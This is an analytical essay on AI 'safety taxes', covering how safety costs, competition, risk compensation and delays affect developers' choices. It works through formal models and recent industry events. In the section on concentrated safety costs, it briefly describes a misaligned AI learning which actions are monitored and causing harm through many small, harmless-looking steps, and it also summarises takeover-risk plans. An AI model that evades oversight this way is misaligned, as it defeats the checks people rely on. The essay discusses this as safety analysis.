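A company's view of what is too expensive could also affect other developers. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) suggests that a company might keep a technique secret to avoid criticism for not using it. The essay describes itself as partly speculative and has no confirmed case of a company doing this for that reason. If companies do this, a developer with a larger safety budget might never hear about a technique it would have used.

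### Large taxes on small amounts of work

A developer may be able to afford a very large tax if it applies to only a small part of the work. As with best-of-$n$ sampling, multiplying a fraction $f$ of the cost by $m$ raises the total by $f \times (m - 1)$. In Leike's example, a 1,000% tax on alignment research done by AI therefore brought that research to only 11% of the development budget.

Leike thinks this kind of research can bear a high tax because the AI systems doing it don't have to win customers, only produce the research for an amount that people can afford. If one discovery could solve alignment permanently, success would depend on whether people could raise the money in time. If they can raise $100 billion, they can afford a project that costs $1 billion without the tax and $11 billion with it. Reducing the tax would then save money without changing the outcome.

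The 11% figure holds over several generations of AI only if the tax doesn't grow much from one to the next. If each new generation instead made alignment research another 11 times as expensive relative to developing the model, the research would cost 11% as much as the first model and 121% as much as the second. Delay is also harder to accept than expense, so a developer might pay for 11 times as much computing but be unwilling to wait 11 times as long. If alignment research falls behind AI capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which Leike expects to be very difficult to coordinate.

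Gooen applies similar arithmetic to everyday use of AI in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026). Making 0.1% of an AI system's actions 100 times as expensive adds 0.001 × 99, or about 10%, to the total cost. These would be the actions that could cause a catastrophe, and a slower or more thoroughly vetted AI could handle them. Gooen suggests looking for the most critical tasks, such as developing advanced AI models, and designing work so that the critical steps happen in only a few places. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having the others send them requests.

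The 10% estimate assumes that critical actions normally cost about the same as other actions. If they use ten times as much computing as the average action, they account for 1% of the cost, and making them 100 times as expensive nearly doubles the total. Sorting mistakes would also raise the cost. If a system identifies every critical action but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 1.1% of all actions, most of them harmless, would get the expensive treatment. That would add roughly 109% to the total cost instead of 10%.

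Gooen acknowledges a more basic objection, that the risk might be spread across a very large number of tasks. If every action were equally risky, treating 0.1% of actions would remove at most 0.1% of the risk, and treating half of them would make the whole system about 50 times as expensive. Gooen doesn't expect the risk to be spread so widely if companies make a decent effort to contain it, but gives no measurements.

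Gooen's expectation seems reasonable for ordinary accidents, because a mistake in a company's main database is obviously worse than one in a test copy. It is less convincing for an AI that is trying to cause harm. The AI could learn which actions get extra safeguards and use other actions to do harm, perhaps in many small steps that each look harmless.

### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

A developer can also decide in advance that a model must follow certain rules even when they make it less useful. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models and opened a six-week consultation. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that a model must fail at its task, rather than work around the rules, if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. Businesses that build products with the models can set their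 own policies, and users can express preferences, but the code overrides both.

The draft also makes some long tasks slower, because a model working by itself can't continue past an agreed stopping point without new permission. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), neither businesses nor users can override the draft's bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

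Unlike a safety budget, the rule about failing a task sets no limit on how much usefulness Microsoft will give up. If a model can finish a $1 million job only by breaking the code, Microsoft gives up the whole job. The average loss could still be small. If the code prevents one task in 1,000, and those tasks are worth no more than the others, the loss is at most 0.1% of the total value. The word "meaningfully" leaves Microsoft some room to decide which violations are too minor to count.

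Nobody can measure the actual loss yet, because Microsoft wasn't using the draft to train its models when the draft was published. The company planned a revised version for late 2026, to guide development from 2027. The draft is therefore much stronger evidence of what Microsoft intends than of what it will do when the rule starts losing it customers.

Hennis also points out that the code doesn't cover other models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. When an MAI model fails a task under the code, Microsoft could still offer the customer one of those other models. It would then lose less than a paired experiment on the MAI model suggests, but the code wouldn't have kept the task from being done.

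### When the internal comparison is enough

The internal comparison is most reliable when an engineer chooses between two techniques that make a system equally safe. If one lowers the system's test score by 3 points and the other by 5, and they are otherwise the same, the first is better whatever rivals are doing. The choice is harder if one technique reduces performance and the other causes a delay. In Kokotajlo's imagined futures, for example, a 100-day delay is disastrous in one kind of contest and hardly matters in another.

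A developer with a known safety budget can also decide to use a technique if the tax is well within that budget. Anthropic's latest filters add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run its model. A company willing to accept 5% could use similar filters without asking why its limit is 5%. This assumes that the company wants the reduction in risk and isn't choosing measures mainly to please someone else.

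Deciding whether to use a technique at all is harder. A manager can ignore rivals only if they will behave the same way whichever option the developer ships, and if each point of the model's score is worth the same to the developer wherever it stands in the rankings. A company whose customers have signed long contracts might come close to meeting these conditions, but a company whose customers always buy the highest-scoring model does not. A technique that lowers its model's score by 5 points could lose that second company no customers if no rival's score is close, and all of them if a rival is just behind.

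A known budget can also change suddenly if the developer set it with a competitor in mind. A company might accept a 5% tax while its nearest rival is a year behind, then reject the same technique after the rival's next release.

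## When does the internal comparison hide pressure from rivals?

When a rival releases a better model, a paired experiment still shows the safe design scoring 5 points lower than the same model without the technique. But the developer may now lose customers over those 5 points, and may rush its next model in response. The rival's model may also be dangerous, and the developer's technique doesn't make it safer.

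### Customers who can switch

Suppose again that a company has a million customers who each value its unconstrained model at $100 a year and its safe design at $90. Suppose also that it spends $45 a year serving each customer. With no rival, the company can charge the full value, so choosing the safe design lowers its yearly profit from $55 million to $45 million, a fall of 18%.

Now suppose a rival sells a model as good as the unconstrained one for $60. The company can then charge at most $60 for its unconstrained model and $50 for the safe design, so choosing the safe design cuts its profit from $15 million to $5 million, or by two thirds. If it charges $60 for the safe design, it loses every customer who can switch freely. The technique makes the product worth $10 less to customers with or without the rival, but the rival leaves the company with far less profit to absorb the loss.

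Leike describes this pressure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If several companies have equally capable pre-trained models and only one has a performance tax, meaning that alignment makes its model worse at some skill, customers who care about that skill have a reason to leave. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, because a company that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. The danger is greatest for models that businesses use through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model, because switching to another company's API is easy.

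Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer such measures, and more people adopted them. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, which would have attracted users even if its safeguards had been just as strict.

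OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the safeguards by giving randomly chosen users a version with lighter safeguards and counting how many people in each group left for a competitor. Testing the two versions on a fixed set of requests would have shown how often the safeguards interfered, but not how many customers left because of them.

### Building sooner and bigger

Competition also affects what the developer would ship without the technique. Suppose that without rivals, a developer would release a modest model next year, with a 3% risk of a major accident. Because it has rivals, it instead releases a much more capable model this year. That model has a 10% risk, which a safety technique reduces to 5%. The technique halves the risk compared with shipping the same model without it. But even with the technique, competition has raised the risk from 3% to 5%. The internal comparison doesn't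 show this increase because it only compares two versions of the more capable model.

Nobody can observe what AI companies would build without competitors, but many of their employees think the competitive pressure is strong. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down. The signatories chose to sign a call for action, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. They also didn't estimate how much this pressure speeds the companies up.

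A developer that hurries can also make its rivals hurry. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence and so gives other companies a reason to race too. On this view, Anthropic helped create part of the pressure it faces from rivals.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why even a worried developer might keep going. Suppose it believes that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. With no rivals, it could avoid the 20% risk by stopping, but if it stops while others continue, the chance of a good outcome falls to 60%. Its rivals can reason the same way. If two companies each believe they are the safer one, both will hurry, though at least one of them must be wrong.

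### One careful developer among several

A technique can work well for the company that invented it and still barely reduce the total risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

If one developer halves its own risk to 1%, the total risk falls only to about 8.7%. If all five do so, it falls to 4.9%. An engineer at the first developer would measure the same overhead and the same halving of risk from the technique in both cases.

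The other four might have good reasons not to use it. A technique that suits one model can damage another, as Huang and colleagues found when they trained several models on the same safety examples. A developer may also lack the data and software that make a technique cheap for its inventor. Or its leaders may not think the risk justifies any loss.

Anthropic has made a similar argument about pausing. According to a summary by Fudan University, its June 2026 report concluded that a lab that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its broader safety aims. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* adds that Anthropic wanted the leading labs to join any pause and to have a credible way of showing that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine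 he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

His suspicion is understandable, since a company that wants to keep going benefits from the argument that stopping alone is pointless. The argument could still be right. But it applies more strongly to a pause than to a technique, because a lab that publishes a cheap technique makes it easier for others to adopt, while a lab that pauses doesn't make it easier for its rivals to pause.

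### A model of developers competing for one prize

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put these pressures into a formal model. Several developers compete to build a technology that could cause a disaster. Each buys computing power at a price $r$ per unit and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. All of them choose at the same time. For each developer, the resulting levels of performance $p$ and safety $s$ are

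$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

$A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance work, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly extra computing improves each. $\theta$ is the strength of the trade-off. More capable systems are harder to make safe if $\theta$ is positive, and performance has no effect on safety if it is zero.

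A developer's chance of winning, $q$, is its share of everyone's total performance, so a developer that performs as well as its only rival wins half the time. Its safety level is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so a level of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. In the main version of the model, even a developer that loses can cause a disaster. If two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding one, the chance $\sigma$ that both do is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

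The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses $d$. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

$$u = \sigma q - (1 - \sigma)\,d - r\,(X_s + X_p)$$

To see how a rival affects the choice of a technique, suppose that $d$ is 0.5 and two developers each start with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. One considers moving some computing from performance to safety, which would lower its performance by 10% and raise its own chance of avoiding disaster to 91%. The table gives its payoffs before subtracting the computing bill, which is the same either way.

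| Developer's starting position | Chance of winning without → with the technique | Payoff without → with the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50.0% → 47.4% | 0.310 → 0.297 |
| Ten times its rival's performance | 90.9% → 90.0% | 0.641 → 0.647 |

The developer with a large lead gains by using the technique, but the one level with its rival does better without it. A paired experiment would show the same 10% loss and the same safety gain for both.

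Jensen and colleagues searched for Nash equilibria, sets of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Their program found them by repeatedly adjusting each developer's choice to suit the others' until the choices stopped changing. They tested their conclusions about the model at many combinations of parameters but did not prove them.

The model's main result is that, when the developers are identical, a higher price of computing makes disaster less likely if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$ and more likely if it is smaller. Cheaper computing therefore raises the risk only when safety gets harder quickly as performance improves. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, so the dividing line is at $\theta = 1$. If a developer quadruples its spending on both performance and safety, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by $4^{\,0.5 - 0.5\theta}$. With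 $\theta = 1.5$, odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1, so the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90% to 86%. With $\theta = 0.5$, that chance rises from 90% to 93%.

They also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make disaster more likely. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that safety can be especially low when one developer is only slightly ahead, because those behind may give up safety to catch up. For the same reason, subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its competitor can raise the total risk.

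In this model, the size of the prize doesn't depend on how capable the winning system is, so a developer with no rivals has no reason to pursue performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result about large subsidies wouldn't strictly hold if developers valued performance for its own sake. The model therefore isolates the effect of rivalry but leaves out customers and impatience, which would tempt even a monopolist to skip a safety technique.

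### More competitors and closer races

In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader that stops short of full safety chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, so halving its lead halves its safety. Extra competitors tend to shrink the lead. If firms' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of $n$ firms is $1/(n+1)$, or one third for two firms and one sixth for five. If each firm also thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, its enmity is 1 and the leader's safety level equals its lead. The average chance of disaster then rises from 67% with two firms to 83% with five. These percentages are so high because the model assumes that firms can gain speed only by giving up safety, and they shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

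The two models give different results for very small leads. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, any lead makes the leader safer, whereas in the one by Jensen and colleagues, a slight lead can be worse than none. One likely reason is that only the winner can cause a disaster in Armstrong's model, while in the main version of Jensen's, a struggling competitor that cuts corners can cause one without winning.

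### How far ahead was Claude Fable 5.2?

To use these models, or just to subtract a tax from a lead, a developer has to know how far ahead it is, and an example from November 2026 shows how hard that can be. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point gap is worth about four months.

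The gap lasted eight days. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra in a rough tie with Fable at the top of the index. OpenAI can't have built the model in eight days, so it must already have had something close to it when Fable came out. Anthropic was four months ahead of OpenAI's best public model, but perhaps not ahead of its unreleased ones.

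Suppose Anthropic had relied on the public scores and held Fable back for three months of extra safety work. It would have expected to release the model with a month of its lead left, but would have matched GPT-6.2 Astra almost three months late.

On the day of Fable's release, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* of the "inevitable competing models" that OpenAI and Google would soon release. But predicting that a rival will respond is much easier than knowing which week it will do so and how good its model will be.

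A developer's lead can look smaller than it is when the developer has unreleased models. Two days before Fable 5.2 came out, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008. That model may have been Fable 5.2 or something stronger.

Converting points to months adds another error. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising. If scores on the index sped up by the same factor, 5 points would correspond to about two months of progress, with a range of six weeks to a little over three months.

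The index itself is uncertain too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, 3 points below the score Epoch later used to compare it with Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, 3 points is about eleven weeks of progress. Lee also found that the leader depended on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A developer whose technique slightly weakens its model could therefore lose customers to different rivals, depending on whether the technique affects programming or mathematics.

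Other tests give different rankings. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on specialist work such as chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering, and called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive".

### Plans that depend on months of lead

The difference between a four-month lead and a tie matters a great deal to some proposals for handling advanced AI. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out several plans that depend on how much political will there is. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment. Plan D relies on a small team with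 limited computing power inside a company that mostly doesn't care, much like Shlegeris's ten employees. Plan E is the case where almost nobody makes an effort, and Greenblatt thinks the priority there is to build political will.

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, but they reflect how much he thinks time and willingness together affect that risk.

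A four-month delay would fit comfortably within Plan C. A company tied with its rivals couldn't carry out the plan, which consists of using up a lead, even if its leaders cared as much about safety as the plan requires. It could still use techniques that cause no delay and ask its government to slow its rivals.

A company might also underestimate its lead and reject a two-month safety project that it easily had time for. Companies guard their unreleased models closely, so each is probably guessing about its rivals' progress, and a company that assumes its rivals are further along, just to be careful, will take less care over safety.

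### Six weeks of delay, or two or three days

Anthropic chose to postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. As Rojas notes, this didn't affect the availability of the models it already sells, so customers had no immediate reason to leave. Any commercial loss will come later, if a rival releases its next model first.

The delay is six weeks relative to Anthropic's own earlier schedule, but its effect on when dangerous AI arrives is probably much smaller. Using its own model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

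Lifland points out that Anthropic is continuing its research in the meantime. Its staff can keep improving their methods and use them when pre-training begins. So the gap between six weeks and three days doesn't come only from competition, and it would probably be large even if Anthropic had no rivals.

The estimate also doesn't measure everything the delay achieves. If Anthropic's security work during the six weeks prevents a theft of the model, the benefit could be large even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

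A shorter delay can have more effect if it happens repeatedly. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland predicts that following this rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are no longer than this because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

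These delays do less for the world if only one company accepts them. If a rival is level with Anthropic and doesn't wait, it can reach the same milestones on the original date. If both slow down by the same amount, neither loses ground. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought this had roughly happened, because safety problems had also slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

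Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, even a company nine months ahead of all its rivals couldn't make AI safe enough by slowing down until they caught up.

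### Can safety attract customers and imitators?

Safety doesn't always put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and Jensen and colleagues suggest that few people would buy a self-driving car that wasn't both capable and safe. In their model, this kind of market has a low or even negative $\theta$, so a developer gives up little or nothing by being careful. But an AI disaster, unlike a car crash, would mostly harm people other than the customer.

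Investors didn't seem to react badly to Anthropic's announcement either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a newly listed company whose shares had fallen below their offer price a week earlier, but it counts against the idea that any voluntary delay will immediately frighten shareholders.

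Restraint may also spread to other companies, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If practices do spread this way, the total benefit of a technique could be larger than its effect on the inventor's own models, which is the opposite of the example with five developers.

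Amodei is well placed to observe recruitment at Anthropic, but also has an obvious motive to believe that its strategy works. Becoming interested in a practice is also easier than giving something up to adopt it. Stronger evidence would be a list of practices that Anthropic introduced, with the dates when rivals adopted them and what the rivals gave up to do so. One candidate is access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to in September. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

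Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but worries that it could lead other companies to overestimate a practice's importance, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about it. He also thinks Anthropic's idea of the highest standard is still far too low. If he is right, rivals could copy it faithfully and remain unsafe.

Amodei says the strategy works best for the company in the lead but still works to some extent for one that is behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place, since a company could set a good example from second. Dropping a safeguard may also make it easier for rivals to drop theirs, because some companies' safety rules refer to what competitors do.

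## Can a safer design lead its developer to ship something riskier?

A paired experiment compares two versions of the same model, but a developer with a new safety technique may use the extra safety to release a more capable model or to offer the model to more people. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. It can happen even when the developer has no rivals, and it can cancel some or all of the technique's benefit.

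### Seat belts, airbags and faster driving

The best-known study of risk compensation is a 1975 paper on car safety by the economist Sam Peltzman. In 1966 the United States adopted rules requiring seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. Peltzman estimated how many people would have died on the roads without the rules, compared this with the actual number, and found no benefit. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he explains that the rules seemed to have caused more accidents but less harmful ones, so about as many drivers died as before. He now calls the study "primitive" and says his critics accept the basic theory but disagree with him about the size of the effect.

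The theory doesn't predict how much more risk people will take when a design is safer. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) explains that an airbag makes fast driving less dangerous for the driver. The driver can then drive as before and be safer, drive faster at the old level of safety, or do some of each. A driver could even speed up so much that the car becomes more dangerous than it was without the airbag.

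Later estimates vary widely. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One's safety changes of 1963–1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

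Winston and his co-authors tried to improve on national statistics by following 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. During that time, about 270 switched to a car with an airbag and about 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, although engineers had estimated that early airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20%. The researchers suggest that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. This is weak evidence, because the researchers couldn't observe how fast anyone drove. Their original sample also had only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so they could easily have missed a 20% reduction.

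In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) matched Israel's speeding tickets for 2018 with the equipment in 2.6 million cars. Car models that warned drivers about leaving their lane, getting too close to the car in front or approaching a pedestrian had roughly 11–14% more tickets than otherwise similar models. The difference appeared only for drivers prone to breaking other traffic rules, as judged by their parking tickets. People who like driving fast may also prefer newer cars with these systems, so the warnings may not have caused the speeding.

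Based on these studies, partial compensation is more likely than full compensation on ordinary roads. The effect probably looked so much larger in Formula One because racing drivers have much more to gain from going slightly faster.

Road safety researchers run a similar paired experiment when they crash-test the same car with and without seat belts. Early tests showed that belts cut the risk of death by 45%. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object that the test leaves out how people drive once they feel safer. They write that to base policy on it is to "mistake the physics of the collision for the economics of the accident". But if drivers barely change their behaviour, the crash test result will be close to the belt's actual effect on the road.

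### A model with one developer

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell applies the same reasoning to a single AI developer. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, $S$. The developer then chooses $C$, which measures how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys the AI, or both. At $C = 0$ the AI is as capable as it can be without any risk of catastrophe. Above that level, the chance that humanity survives is

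$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

If $S$ is 2, for example, the chance of survival is 61% when $C$ is 1 and 37% when $C$ is 2. For any given $C$ above zero, more safety work makes survival more likely.

The developer's payoff is 0 if there is a catastrophe and $C + k$ if there isn't. The number $k$ is how much better the developer considers life without risky AI than a catastrophe. It is positive for anyone who would rather do without such AI than die from it. The developer's expected payoff is therefore

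$$U = e^{-C/S}\,(C + k)$$

To find the best choice of $C$, differentiate this with respect to $C$:

$$\frac{dU}{dC} = e^{-C/S}\left(1 - \frac{C + k}{S}\right)$$

The derivative is zero when $C + k = S$, so the developer chooses $C = S - k$. If $S$ is smaller than $k$, this would be negative, and the developer stays at $C = 0$. Otherwise, putting $C = S - k$ back into the formula for survival gives

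$$P = e^{-(1 - k/S)}$$

If $k$ is 0, the chance of survival is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, however much safety work anyone does, because the developer uses all the extra safety to increase capability. If $k$ is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, safety work makes survival less likely once $S$ is larger than $k$. The table shows what happens when $k$ is 1.

| Safety work, $S$ | Capability chosen, $C$ | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff |
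|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |

Safety work makes survival more likely only if $k$ is negative, which means the developer considers life without risky AI worse than a catastrophe. With $k = -1$, the same three amounts of safety work give survival chances of 14%, 22% and 29%. This developer already takes enormous risks when there is little safety work, so it can't increase its risk-taking as much.

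When $k$ is positive, a safer design raises the risk because of how much capability the developer then chooses to add. The developer keeps adding capability until one more unit would raise its payoff by the same percentage as it lowers the chance of survival. The percentage gain is proportional to $1/(C + k)$ and the percentage loss to $1/S$. With $k = 1$, when $S$ doubles from 2 to 4, the loss halves, so the developer continues until $C + 1$ has also doubled from 2 to 4, which means $C$ has tripled from 1 to 3. The risk goes up because capability has grown proportionally more than safety work.

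Trammell compares this to a government paying for better carrot farming so that carrots get cheaper and people eat more of them. In his model, safety work reduces how much each unit of capability lowers the chance of survival, so the developer chooses more capability.

The developer isn't making a mistake by its own standards, since its expected payoff rises in every row of the table. But someone else might value life without risky AI as much as the developer does and get only a tenth as much benefit from capability. That person's expected payoff falls from 1.00 to 0.67 and then to 0.61, so they would have been better off if nobody had done the extra safety work.

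### What if capability has limited benefits?

The result doesn't depend on the exact formula for survival. In reply to a comment, Trammell tries $P = 1 - C^2/S$ with $k = 0$. The developer then chooses $C = \sqrt{S/3}$, so the chance of survival is two thirds for any amount of safety work.

A much more important assumption is that the developer can always gain more by increasing capability. Suppose instead that raising $C$ above 3 brings no benefit, and that $k$ is still 1. Up to $S = 4$, the developer behaves as before. Beyond that point it has no reason to raise $C$, so all further safety work goes into making survival more likely.

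| Safety work, $S$ | Capability chosen, $C$ | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 3 | 61% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% |

As safety work increases, the chance of survival falls at first and then recovers. Getting back to 61% takes three times as much safety work as it took to fall to 61%.

Aircraft seem to have followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be few crashes. Early improvements made flying safe enough to become common, which led to more crashes in total. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little reason to respond by flying recklessly, because that would only have made tickets slightly cheaper and flights a few minutes shorter.

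Heroin may still be on the downward part of the curve. Trammell points out that it kills fewer people than alcohol, partly because its dangers put most people off. He thinks that if someone made it as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually kill more people.

He expects the gains from AI to have some limit too, and thinks compensation is usually only partial. But he thinks it could become a bigger problem if developers learn to build systems that offer enormous benefits along with large risks. A developer that forgoes most of those benefits because of the danger has a lot of room to respond to better safety by pursuing more of them.

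A technique that makes a moderately capable model much safer, without doing the same for a far more capable model, gives the developer a reason to stay with the less capable one. Trammell recommends looking for such techniques, other things being equal. But if developers are going to build the most capable systems anyway, somebody still has to make those systems safe.

### Are developers holding back at all?

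One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that the model described AI companies at the time, because none of them seemed to be showing "meaningful restraint". A company that ships the most capable system it can build, whatever the danger, can't respond to a safety technique by shipping something more capable, so the technique reduces the risk.

Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint yet but thought there was a good chance this would change. It has to some extent, as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment tests, and Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations. These companies now have something to release if their safeguards improve, which makes risk compensation a greater concern at a cautious company than at a careless one. The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario would have little reason to worry about it, since their company is already going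 as fast as it can.

The same commenter thought that much technical safety research helps developers agree on how dangerous AI is. This could make the most optimistic developer less likely to press ahead while the others hold back. Such research would be valuable even if developers fully offset every safety improvement by taking more risk.

Another commenter questioned the formula for the developer's payoff, since many safety researchers also expect huge benefits from AI and the same formula might describe them as well. On this view, developers and safety researchers want similar things but disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Trammell replied that their preferences probably differ too, because someone who mainly wants wonderful results for people alive today has more reason to hurry than someone who cares equally about all future generations. But he accepted that beliefs could be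 the larger difference.

The effect persists in Trammell's model even when the developer has mistaken beliefs. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the developer believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they really have. It then chooses $C = 2S - 1$. With $S = 2$, the chance of survival is 22%, compared with 61% if the developer's beliefs were accurate. Doubling $S$ to 4 lowers the chance from 22% to 17%.

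In this example, correcting the developer's mistake would help far more than any realistic amount of safety work. A third participant in the discussion similarly concluded that researchers should tell people when a technique reduces risk less than it seems to. This works only if the disagreement is about facts, because better evidence will not sway a developer that already knows the odds and wants the capability anyway.

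### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a related problem, the "dangerous valley". If an AI system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer won't release it, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. If the system is very well aligned, the developer releases it and the public is mostly safe. Between these extremes, the system can be safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for everyone else.

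The valley exists because a developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a release would be worth $10 billion to the developer and $20 billion to society as a whole, including the developer. A disaster would cost society $1 trillion but the developer only $50 billion, because it can't lose more than the company is worth.

| Risk of disaster | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release |
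|---|---|---|
| 40% | −$10 billion | −$380 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | −$80 billion |
| 1% | $9.5 billion | $10 billion |

The developer gains from releasing the system if the risk is below 20%, but society gains only if the risk is below 2%. A technique that cuts the risk from 40% to 10% therefore leads to a harmful release that would not otherwise have happened. A better technique that cuts the risk to 1% makes everyone better off.

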